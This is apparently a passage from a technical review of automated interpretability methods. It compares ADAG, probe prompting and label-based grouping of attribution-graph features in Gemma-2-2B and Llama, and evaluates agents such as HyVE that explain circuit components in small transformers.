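1. The pipeline ranks the features in the graph by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, normally 95%.
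2. A language model reads the original prompt and lists the concepts that should be involved. For the Dallas prompt, these include Dallas, Texas, Austin and the idea of a capital.
3. It writes four or five short probe prompts about these concepts, with wording close to the original. Examples are "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
4. The pipeline runs the probes through the subject model. For each feature, it records which token has the highest activation on each probe, and how concentrated the activity is. The summary of these measurements is the feature's cross-prompt activation signature.
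5. Fixed rules turn the signature into a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

There are four roles, and a feature gets the first one whose conditions it meets:

| Role | Main conditions | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Same peak token on at least 80% of probes, and no other peak token | iPhone |
| "Say" feature | Peaks on function words such as "is", much more strongly than on content words; layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
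| Relationship | Activity spread over much of the prompt | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks mostly on content words, or is in one of the earliest layers | Hopper |

The Hopper feature, from a prompt about the painting *Nighthawks*, is active on "Edward", "Hopper" and parts of the painting's title. Features that fit none of the roles, or that behave inconsistently across the probes, stay ungrouped.

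The advantage of using several probes is clearest for "say" features. One feature in layer 20 is active at "is" on the Dallas prompt, so from that prompt alone it could be a detector for the word "is". It is also active at "is" on the probes, but most strongly where "capital" follows shortly afterwards. A plain detector for "is" would not be expected to activate more strongly in that context. The pipeline names the feature "Say (capital)" by taking the nearest content word within seven tokens after the peak. The search direction depends on the function word, so for "of" the pipeline searches earlier words instead.

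The order of the rules can cause mistakes. A feature that peaks on "is" in every probe meets the conditions for a one-word detector before the pipeline checks whether it is a "say" feature. The function words are also specific to English, and the pipeline failed on a French prompt about opposites until Birardi added French function words.

Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by trial and error on a few graphs and then kept them fixed. The exact values don't seem to matter much, since moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But when they applied standard clustering algorithms to the signatures, the best fits had between 8 and 13 clusters, so the four roles probably combine several kinds of behaviour.

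In the 2025 version, probe prompting's groups were more consistent than groups based on the cosine similarity of activations. The share of a group's features with the same peak token was 0.425, compared with 0.183. This is partly because probe prompting uses peak tokens to form the groups. Its groups were also less compact geometrically, so a clustering with a good silhouette score isn't necessarily the easiest to interpret.

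### When one feature gets two names

A language model that can answer the question writes the probes, so the method can only find groups for concepts that this model included in them. The probes for Dallas mention no state other than Texas and no capital other than Austin. A feature that promotes capitals in general would peak just before "Austin" on these probes, and the pipeline could name it "Say (Austin)".

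Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland and found 148 features that occur in both. The pipeline put 119 of them in the same supernode both times and 29 in different ones. Of these 29, 15 moved from "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph to "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four moved from "Texas" to "California".

Birardi and Paulo count these as appropriate changes, since the feature's role changes with the question. But if the same feature is active before both "Austin" and "Sacramento", the simplest explanation is that it promotes capitals, or perhaps place names. The label "Say (Austin)" then correctly describes where the feature is active on one set of probes, but would mislead anyone trying to work out how the model chose Austin over Sacramento.

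The name also isn't based on measured effects on the output. The pipeline finds "Austin" in the text of the probe, while ADAG's output lists give estimates of how much the feature contributes to each candidate answer. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes, such as one about Sacramento in the Dallas set, which would catch some of these errors.

### Completeness and replacement

Birardi and Paulo use two scores, completeness and replacement, to measure how much of a graph its supernodes cover. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the scores for whole attribution graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies them that way to unpruned graphs from 300 conversations, counting only error nodes as unexplained. When the scores are applied to supernodes, every feature outside the groups also counts as unexplained.

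Completeness considers one step at a time. For each node *n*, let *g(n)* be the share of its input that comes directly from tokens or grouped features, and *I(n)* its influence on the output. Then

```
completeness = Σ I(n) · g(n) / Σ I(n)
```

Replacement is measured over whole paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, so a path that passes through three grouped features and one ungrouped feature doesn't count at all.

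This makes replacement the stricter score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output is three steps from the token "Dallas" and 80% of the input at each step comes from grouped features or tokens. Completeness is then 0.80, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

On the Dallas graph, the pipeline sorted 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. These scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-annotated graph.

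The comparison is unfair to the human annotators, because the automatic groups contain more than 20 times as many features. Adding a feature to a group can never lower replacement and usually raises completeness. Grouping every feature in the graph would give the highest scores (0.90 and 0.72 for Dallas in the 2025 version), but a reader would learn nothing from it. The human annotators' completeness of 0.70 with about 20 well-chosen features is arguably more impressive.

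Neither score depends on how the features are divided up. Both would stay the same if we shuffled the 458 features among the eight supernodes at random, or put them all in one supernode called "Texas". The scores measure how much of the graph the groups cover, not whether the right features are together or whether the names are correct.

### Swapping one state for another

The June 2026 version tests the supernode names by intervention. If the "Texas" and "Say (Austin)" supernodes contain what their names suggest, activating them on a question about another state should make the model answer "Austin".

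For the prompt about Oakland, the test multiplies the features in the California groups by −2, to suppress the original answer, and the features in the Texas groups by a large positive number, normally 20. Attention is free to change, unlike in an attribution graph. The swap counts as a success if the target answer appears in the ten tokens the model then generates. This criterion is fairly lenient, since one distinctive word of the answer is enough.

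Birardi and Paulo did this with Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. They compared their groups with the hand-annotated ones and with several controls:

| Texas features amplified | Successful swaps, out of 49 | Features amplified per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| Human groups with shuffled names | 0 | 3.4 |
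| 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features, ungrouped | 3 | 21 |

The control with shuffled names is the most informative. Each attempt amplifies only groups whose names match a chosen part of the question, such as the state. Shuffling the names changes which features the test amplifies, but not the pool of features or the number of attempts. With shuffled names, the success rate fell from 38 to 0. This is strong evidence that the names in the human graph identify the features that matter, and that the swaps don't succeed simply because the test allows many attempts.

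The automatic groups succeeded on only two more of the 49 swaps than the human groups, which isn't a meaningful difference. The human groups needed about four features per attempt, compared with almost 100 for the automatic groups, and the human groups typically worked at about half the strength (a median multiplier of 2.0, against 4.1). Many of the features that raised the automatic graph's completeness may therefore be unnecessary for producing "Austin".

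The only public hand-annotated graph was the one for Dallas, so the features to suppress in the other 49 states came from the automatic groups in every row of the table, even for the human groups. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing the Texas features rather than two complete methods.

The rows for influential features show that a feature's influence in the graph is a poor guide to whether amplifying it will produce a particular answer. However, these controls used all their features at once, while the grouped features could be tried in different combinations. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo let the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features inherit the automatic names, and tried the same combinations. The success rates were 63%, 69% and 82%, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without names. Selecting features by name evidently raises the success rate a great deal, even when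 the starting set is chosen by influence alone.

### How much the settings matter

Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. Birardi and Paulo also ran the test on three other kinds of question, which ask for the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's artist.

These headline rates use the best settings for each pair. Every question involves three concepts, for example a city, its state and the capital, and the test can amplify the groups for any one, two or all three of them. This gives seven combinations. If a swap fails at a multiplier of 20, the test also searches for another strength, starting with values from 0.1 to 20. The appendices contain enough detail to separate the effects of these choices:

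| Questions about | Pairs | All three concepts, default strength | Best fixed combination | Best combination for each pair | With searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

For states, most of the improvement comes from selecting a different combination for each pair after seeing which one works. Searching for a better strength then adds only three points. The 72.8% therefore measures how often at least one combination of the groups can produce the swap. Someone choosing the settings in advance should expect a success rate closer to 31.4%, or to 43.6% if they knew which combination tends to work for states.

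The best fixed combination leaves out the city for states and the character for books. Birardi and Paulo explain that city features represent the input, while state and capital features determine the answer. This makes sense because the prompt still contains "Oakland" during the swap, so amplifying Dallas features gives the model two conflicting cities without specifying which capital to name.

Random features rarely produced the target answer. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets with the same number of features in each layer as the real groups, and searched for the best strength. The success rates were 0.7% for states, 0% for books, 7.6% for products and 1.1% for paintings. The 0.7% figure is far below 72.8% but uncertain, because another row of the same table lists 4.6%, also far below, for random sets without a search, and the best of several attempts can't succeed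 less often than the average one.

A further control used the most influential features, with the same total influence as the successful groups. It succeeded in 4.2% of swaps for states, 4.4% for books, 1.1% for products and 7.1% for the 56 pairs of paintings in this comparison. The groups succeeded in 16.1% of swaps on those 56 pairs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Birardi and Paulo, in their ICML abstract *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, conclude that the supernodes have the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains. The evidence supports this well for states and books and reasonably well for products, but it is too weak for paintings. Paintings are difficult partly because a first name such as "Claude" or "Pablo" has many associations unrelated to art. The painting graphs also have the highest share of error nodes of the four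 domains, at 17%, so the supernodes can capture less of the computation.

### What failed swaps reveal

Suppressing an answer is much easier than producing a specific new one. With the default settings, the original capital disappeared from the model's output in 92.8% of the swaps between states, but also in 83.4% of attempts with random features. So if suppressing the California features stops the model from answering "Sacramento", that alone is weak evidence that the features have anything to do with California.

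ADAG's results on the Dallas question also come from removing features, but removing most of the other clusters had almost no effect. This may be because ADAG's intervention is weaker than the swap test's. ADAG sets one cluster to zero, while the swap test reverses the sign of a much larger set and also amplifies other features.

A swap that suppresses the old answer but produces the wrong new one can reveal that a group of features is misnamed. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model mentioned Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, but not the capital, Topeka. The Kansas group apparently represents cities in Kansas more than the link to its capital. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the intended answer was the founder, Palmer Luckey, but amplifying the "company" group raised the probability of "Rift", the company's headset, to about 55%. The group seems to represent the product, so "company"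 was the wrong name.

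## Can a language model group features by reading their labels?

ADAG and probe prompting both measure how features behave before grouping them. A simpler approach is to give a language model a list of feature labels and ask which ones belong together. For example, the labels "Texas (state)" and "Texas cities" are enough to show that two features belong together, without an attribution profile. Patel and colleagues built a pipeline on this idea because they wanted the simplest method that would still give some insight into the model being studied.

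The pipeline takes few resources to run, and its groups score at least as well as human-made groups in the reported tests. But those tests mostly check the labels, and features with similar labels don't necessarily have the same function.

### Three passes over a list of labels

GPT-5 mini performs every step, on graphs for Gemma-2-2B. It first labels every feature in the pruned graph from example passages and promoted tokens, as described earlier. It uses the prompt under study only to settle ambiguities. Each label consists of a short name and a phrase or two of detail. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is named "say capital city", with the detail that it is active on words like "in" and "the" before places and promotes names such as "Beijing".

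The grouping takes three passes:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It reads the remaining labels in batches of 50. Each feature joins an existing group or stays ungrouped, and only rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

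In every pass, GPT-5 mini's input also includes the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. Because these show that the question is about Dallas and the answer is Austin, GPT-5 mini could guess that there should be a Texas group without reading any labels. To prevent this, Patel and colleagues instruct it to name groups from the labels and not from the prompt or the answer.

Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents if it has around 585. At these prices, annotating the 7,000 Neuronpedia graphs mentioned earlier would cost between $350 and $4,200, whereas a researcher would need thousands of hours to do it.

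### What the instructions assume about a good group

The instructions run to several pages, and many of them turn the habits of human annotators into explicit rules. The strictest rule is to keep "say X" features apart from "X" features. For example, features that promote the word "Texas" and features that represent Texas must go in different groups, because "surface overlap is never enough reason to merge groups with different semantic roles". Features that suppress X must go in a third group.

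Another rule covers words with several meanings. The Dallas graph contains a feature with the accurate but misleading label "capital (economics)". In the third pass, GPT-5 mini should put such features in a group called "capital (general)". This removes the reference to finance, but the new name is no better supported than the old one, because nobody has checked what the feature contributes on this prompt.

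How finely to divide the features depends on the question. The first pass should "prefer two narrow groups over one vague bucket", and the third pass can merge groups if the difference between them doesn't help explain the answer. On the Dallas prompt, several neighbouring states might share a group while Texas has its own.

The pipeline normally leaves features for grammar and sentence structure ungrouped. This makes sense for the Dallas prompt, where groups for "of" and "is" would only add clutter. But Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", where the grammar is of interest because the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The general instructions allow grammatical groups in such cases, but the instructions for the first pass forbid them "under any circumstances".

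Together, the rules define a good supernode as a concept that a non-specialist can name in at most five words and that helps tell the story of the prompt. ADAG instead groups neurons that have similar causes and effects, whether or not anyone can name what they have in common.

The story-based definition makes graphs easier to read, but it could hide unexpected reasoning. In the third pass, GPT-5 mini drops groups that have no clear connection to the expected reasoning or the predicted output, except for competing answers and concepts that are interesting in themselves. If Gemma reached "Austin" by an unexpected route, the features along that route might still look irrelevant. The instructions also ask for groups that feel connected to at least one other group in the graph, but GPT-5 mini isn't given the graph's edges, so it can only judge whether two concepts sound related.

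### Fifteen graphs that people had already annotated

To compare with people, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated for circuit-tracer. The graphs' prompts include analogies ("Mexico:peso :: US:"), a fact about Michael Jordan in three languages, and two simple sums, but not the Dallas question.

They scored each group with two tests. A language model first labels the group's members, then condenses these labels into a single description. It does this for the human groups too, so the names people chose don't affect the scores. In feature detection, a judge model reads the description and ten feature labels, and has to pick the label that belongs to the group. Text detection is the ten-passage test described earlier, applied to a whole group instead of a single feature. The wrong options in both tests come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

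| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, top 200 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 11.6 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
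| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

Human and automatic groups score about the same on text detection, and both score far higher than random groups. Automatic groups score much higher than human groups on feature detection, but this difference is probably weak evidence of which groups are better.

The main problem is that the pipeline groups features with similar labels, and feature detection then measures how well a feature's label matches a description made from the group's labels. Human annotators could also use the graph's edges and the token where each feature was active. If an annotator groups two features with seemingly unrelated labels because both push the model towards "euro", the group will score lower. The pipeline's lead disappears in text detection, where the judge chooses between passages instead of labels.

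Replacing the judge doesn't solve this, because every judge still compares labels with labels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, feature detection was 65.7% for the human groups and 93.3% for the full automatic ones, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 58.3% and 84.9%. These results do make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini was simply favouring its own groups.

The wrong options also become easier to rule out when the pipeline sorts more features. Feature detection stays between 80% and 84% for runs on the top 50 to 200 features, then rises to 93.4% when GPT-5 mini sorts all of them. In the smaller runs, the ungrouped features include hundreds that GPT-5 mini never received, and some of these would fit the group.

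The full run groups 207.5 features on average, and the top-50 run groups 26.9. By a rough calculation, GPT-5 mini would therefore have grouped about 180 of the roughly 558 features left over in the top-50 run if it had been given them. That is nearly a third of the leftovers, or about three of the nine wrong options in each question. The full run has no such wrong options, because its leftovers are exactly the features that GPT-5 mini classed as irrelevant.

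People grouped only 33.7 features per graph, so they must also have left out many relevant ones. The top-50 run is therefore a fairer comparison than the full run, and it reduces the lead from 27 points to 14.

The main benefit of the third pass is that it reduces the number of groups per graph. It makes little difference to the scores. Without it, the number of groups rises from 8.3 to 11.1 per graph, and feature detection falls from 93.4% to 92.3%.

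The human and automatic groups often look alike. For example, both versions of the Michael Jordan graphs contain a basketball group. But for a question about the season after spring, the pipeline produced a "say summer" group, while people made a broader group for seasons. For "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separated countries, nationalities and languages, while people combined them into fewer groups. Neither test can show which version is closer to what Gemma computes.

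### Finding Texas a hundred times

Questions with a known intermediate step are a better test because there is a specific group to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. For example, the question about Munich should involve Germany as the intermediate step and Berlin as the answer. They pruned the graphs for these questions heavily, to between 40 and 80 features.

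The pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 of 100 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but GPT-5 mini didn't group them, and in the last, the graph had no suitable features.

This result is impressive for such a simple method, though the criterion is fairly loose. The researchers searched the group names for the state or country and removed false matches by hand. Either a "Texas" group or a "say Texas" group would count, even though the pipeline's rules treat these as different roles. The test also doesn't check whether the group includes all the relevant features or excludes irrelevant ones.

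To check that the groups affected Gemma's answers, the researchers scaled their activity. Setting a group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability, both for questions Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong. The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because the experiments with swapped states showed that even random features can suppress an answer if the intervention is large enough. A control that doubled the activity of other groups of the same size would strengthen the evidence further, but the researchers don't report one.

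### The same pipeline on neurons

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on Gemma's raw MLP neurons, using the same 100 questions and ADAG's code to build the graphs. A neuron's activation can be negative, so they labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and used the label that matched the activation's sign on the prompt.

GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept, which is plausible. But the neuron graphs also had about 148 nodes each, compared with about 45 for the transcoder graphs, and a longer list includes more features with little influence, which are less likely to be grouped. On the 15 graphs from the human comparison, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features and 45% of the top 150, so list length probably explains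 some of the gap, but not most of it.

Some intermediate steps were also missing from the neuron graphs. For the question about Burlington, the neuron graph had no Vermont group, although the transcoder graph did. No total is reported for the neuron graphs, so we can't compare them with the 97 out of 100. ADAG did find clusters for individual states among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that neurons that are hard to group by their labels may still be grouped by their effects, although differences between the two models could also explain the result.

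### Why addition defeats it

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers to see whether its groups would reveal something similar in Gemma.

They didn't. For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the groups had names such as "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". None of them referred to carrying a digit, estimating the size of the sum or recalling a memorised result. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups into categories:

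| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a particular digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| Promoting a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The groups still scored well on 20 of these graphs, with 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but 87% is much higher than the 66.6% for human groups on the 15 annotated graphs. Groups that explain almost nothing about addition can evidently score higher than groups that researchers carefully made by hand. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. The same caution applies to their comparison with people.

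The problem probably starts with the labels. The five passages for each feature come from ordinary text, where most numbers are years, prices or quantities. A feature that responds to sums near 40 would look like a vague number feature there. Lin introduced a similar style of short label in 2025, with a warning in the announcement that it might miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, although no example had turned up yet. Addition may be an example, since it depends on the relationship between two separate numbers.

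ADAG did better when it used activity from the same neurons across thousands of sums, which makes patterns easier to see. Arora and colleagues ran it on 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B, with 256 clusters. On 18 + 24, one active cluster had the label "sums near 42". Across all the sums, it tended to be active only when the total was around 40 or 140. Another was active when the total was even. The interventions were less convincing, because neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the answer from 42.

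The test may be slightly unfair to the label-based pipeline. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so after "114+405=" it only has to predict the 5 in 519. It may not need to compute the last digit yet, and the researchers don't report checking by hand which of the two paths its features contain. But Gemma still needs a rough estimate of the sum, and the groups don't show where that estimate comes from.

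### Information the pipeline doesn't use

GPT-5 mini receives no information about which layer a feature is in, which token it is active on or which other features it affects. The attribution graph already contains this information, and Patel and colleagues list leaving it out as a limitation. They also point out that people often start at the output and work backwards, while their pipeline treats the features as an unordered list.

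On the Dallas prompt, people found a Texas feature that is active at both "Dallas" and "is". The label is the same in both places, so GPT-5 mini has no basis for putting the two nodes in different groups. But Gemma may be identifying the state at the first node and using it to choose a capital at the second. An analyst explaining the order of the steps would want to put them in separate groups.

Features with the same label can also have different effects. Two features labeled "say capital city" might have opposite effects on whether the model chooses "Austin" or "Oklahoma". ADAG would separate them, while a label-based method would almost certainly merge them.

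### How the three grouping methods compare

| Method | What it reads | What a person sets | Cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, by Arora and colleagues | Attribution profiles over many related prompts | The set of prompts and the number of clusters | About 6 hours on four GPUs to trace 10,000 sums, plus the cost of labelling | Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster cut "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while removing most others changed little |
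| Probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo | Activations on four or five probe prompts | The thresholds for each role and a list of 87 function words | 14–24 minutes on one smaller GPU per graph | 40 of 49 swaps to Texas succeeded, compared with 38 for human groups |
| Label reading, by Patel and colleagues | Feature labels, the prompt and the likely answers | The written rules and how heavily to prune the graph | 5–60 cents per graph, plus making the graph | It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions |

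These results don't support a ranking of the methods. ADAG's results come from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two methods' results come from different transcoders on Gemma-2-2B. Finding a group called "Texas" is also a different task from using that group to change an answer, and the interventions differ in kind and strength.

The scores that don't involve interventions are no easier to compare. Silhouette scores and feature detection both reuse the evidence that formed the groups, so each method would probably score best on its own measure. Completeness and replacement scores would be highest for whichever method grouped the most features.

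A direct comparison should be possible, since the swap test of Birardi and Paulo works with any set of groups and ADAG's code runs on Gemma-2-2B. Someone could group the features of the same graphs in all three ways, then count how often swapping groups from each set changes "Sacramento" to "Austin". None of the three teams has reported doing this.

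## Can an agent work out what each part of a circuit does?

Most of the methods so far give the explainer model a fixed set of evidence and ask it for an interpretation. But people studying an unfamiliar head usually guess what it does, then design an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, as Luger and colleagues did with their sentences about foreign cities. A language model can work the same way if it is set up as an agent, a system that can run experiments and use each result to choose the next one.

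In 2026, two groups of researchers built agents to work out the role of each attention head and MLP layer in a circuit. In both cases, people had already found the circuit.

### Six circuits that experts had already explained

The first agent, from March 2026, runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one part at a time. It starts with 20 example prompts, the token position to examine and a few measurements. It can display a head's attention, patch a part's output, or apply the logit lens, which converts a part's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. On the Dallas prompt, for example, it could patch in a head's output from the Oakland prompt to test whether the head carries information about the place.

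After each round of results, the agent writes two to five hypotheses and plans experiments to decide between them. Its instructions require it to use patching and tell it to try new prompts as well as the original ones. When it considers a hypothesis proven, it summarises the part's role in one to three sentences. Claude then reads all the summaries and groups parts that seem to have the same function, without running any more experiments.

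The developers tested the agent on six circuits that researchers had previously explained by hand:

| Task | Subject model | Parts | Groups named by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient: "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a year so that it is later than another | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
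| Name the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

On average, the agent made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each part. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest expert description. The agent's descriptions and groups agreed fairly well with the experts' but rarely matched them completely.

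For some circuits, this test is easier than it sounds. In the year circuit, the experts put all eight heads in one group and all four MLPs in the other, so a description only has to make clear whether the part is a head or an MLP. In the box circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a single group, which fetches the object. An agent that described every head as fetching the object would be right for 62.5% of them.

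### Does choosing the experiments help?

The developers also tried a much simpler system. They ran all the tools on ten of the prompts, with randomly chosen alternatives for patching, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 the results in a single prompt. This one-shot version did about as well as the agent, so letting Claude choose its own experiments didn't consistently improve its agreement with the experts.

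One possible reason is that the test gives no credit for much of what the agent discovers. The experts call head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small a "name mover", meaning that it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tested this head with other verbs, a different order of names, three people instead of two, and companies instead of people. It reported that the head attends to the person who isn't performing the action, but that this fails for companies. The limitation to people would be useful to know, but a description without it would match "name mover" just as well.

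The extra freedom also didn't prevent speculation. In the same report, the agent says that the head's specialisation makes evolutionary sense, a claim none of its experiments tested.

Another possible reason is that Claude already knew some of the answers. It could recite the published account of the GPT-2 name circuit from memory, so it may have agreed with the experts on that circuit partly because it remembered their account.

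The experts' labels aren't always right either. They had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the developers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the box circuit, one of the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the object attended most to the correct object in only 2% of 500 examples. An agent scored against the experts' labels could lose points for describing such a head accurately.

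*Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result for single features. An agent that could steer the subject model and revise its labels only matched the scores of Delphi, a library that writes labels from example texts. Human experts scored worse than both. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, haven't given interpretability agents clear gains. It is hard to tell whether the agent's experiments are uninformative or the scores fail to measure what they add.

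### Small transformers with known programs

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on circuits whose function is known by design, so the agent was less likely to have memorised the answers and the answers were less open to dispute. The benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers that perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching.

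Most of the work of building these transformers was done in earlier research. Each task starts as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A compiler called Tracr can turn the program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs.

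Gupta and colleagues train their transformers using patching. When a variable in the program corresponds to a particular head, they run the transformer on one input but replace that head's output with its output from another input. They replace the variable's value in the program in the same way, and train the transformer to give the program's answer. They also patch parts that have no role in the program, and penalise the transformer if its answer changes. Together, these two steps put the computation in the intended parts and keep it out of the others. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of patching gave the right result on every validation example.

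InterpBench shows which part implements which variable, but it has no written explanations to compare an agent's answers with. Khan and colleagues wrote these for 163 parts, and gave each part one of five tags:

| Tag | What the part does | Kind of part | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Converts the value at each position into another value | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
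| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

These circuits are tiny, averaging about two parts each, with at most ten. They also contain almost three times as many MLPs as heads, although heads are generally harder to describe.

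### A running fraction, step by step

One transformer in the benchmark reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two parts. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. Then head 1.2, in the second layer, attends equally to all positions up to the current one, which averages the marks:

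```
output(t) = Σ_{j ≤ t} (1/t) · is_x(j)
```

The agent that Khan and colleagues built, called HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives five examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the parts. It doesn't receive the program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, it analysed the MLP as follows:

1. **Observation.** HyVE wrote code to compare the MLP's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while the outputs for the other letters differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07.
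2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x", and does so in the same way at every position.
3. **Validation.** It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with the output for another letter, then did the reverse. The transformer's answer moved by 97% and 99% of the amount expected if the letter itself had changed.
4. **Classification.** It gave the MLP the tag "indicator", which is correct. HyVE sees the list of tags only at this stage, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses.
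5. **Summary.** After analysing both parts, it correctly described the whole task as computing the running proportion of "x".

If the validation step refutes a hypothesis, HyVE writes another, up to three. It gets up to five attempts to run working code in each observation or validation stage.

Head 1.2 was harder to explain. One description correctly said that the head computes the running fraction, but added that it attends more to "x" than to other letters. That can't be right if the head averages the marks, because twice as much attention on "x" would make the third output for c, x, a 2/4 instead of 1/3.

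One of HyVE's validation plans for this head could miss such a mistake. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average value and measure the effect on sequences with different fractions of "x". This would show that the head is needed, but the result could look much the same whether the head attends equally to all letters or more to "x".

### How well did HyVE do?

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE with four language models:

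| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of part descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct whole-task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores look better than they are. Every head in the benchmark is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP has one of the other three tags. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, without any experiments, would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%. The best model scores 15 percentage points higher than this, and Qwen3-Coder scores only three points higher.

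The description scores are more informative. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every description as wrong, partly correct or correct, with half marks for partly correct ones, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. This makes the scores fairly strict, and they agreed well with human ratings on a sample. But even for parts this simple, the best average was only 0.59.

Whole-task descriptions are supposed to build on the part descriptions, yet they scored higher with three of the four models. The examples of inputs and outputs probably explain much of this. HyVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with its findings about the parts, so it can describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit.

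Khan and colleagues removed the stages one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without the observation stage, Claude's whole-task score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, and Gemini's from 0.83 to 0.73. Without the validation stage, the scores fell to 0.65 and 0.69. The models' scores for describing individual parts also fell by six to eight points in each case.

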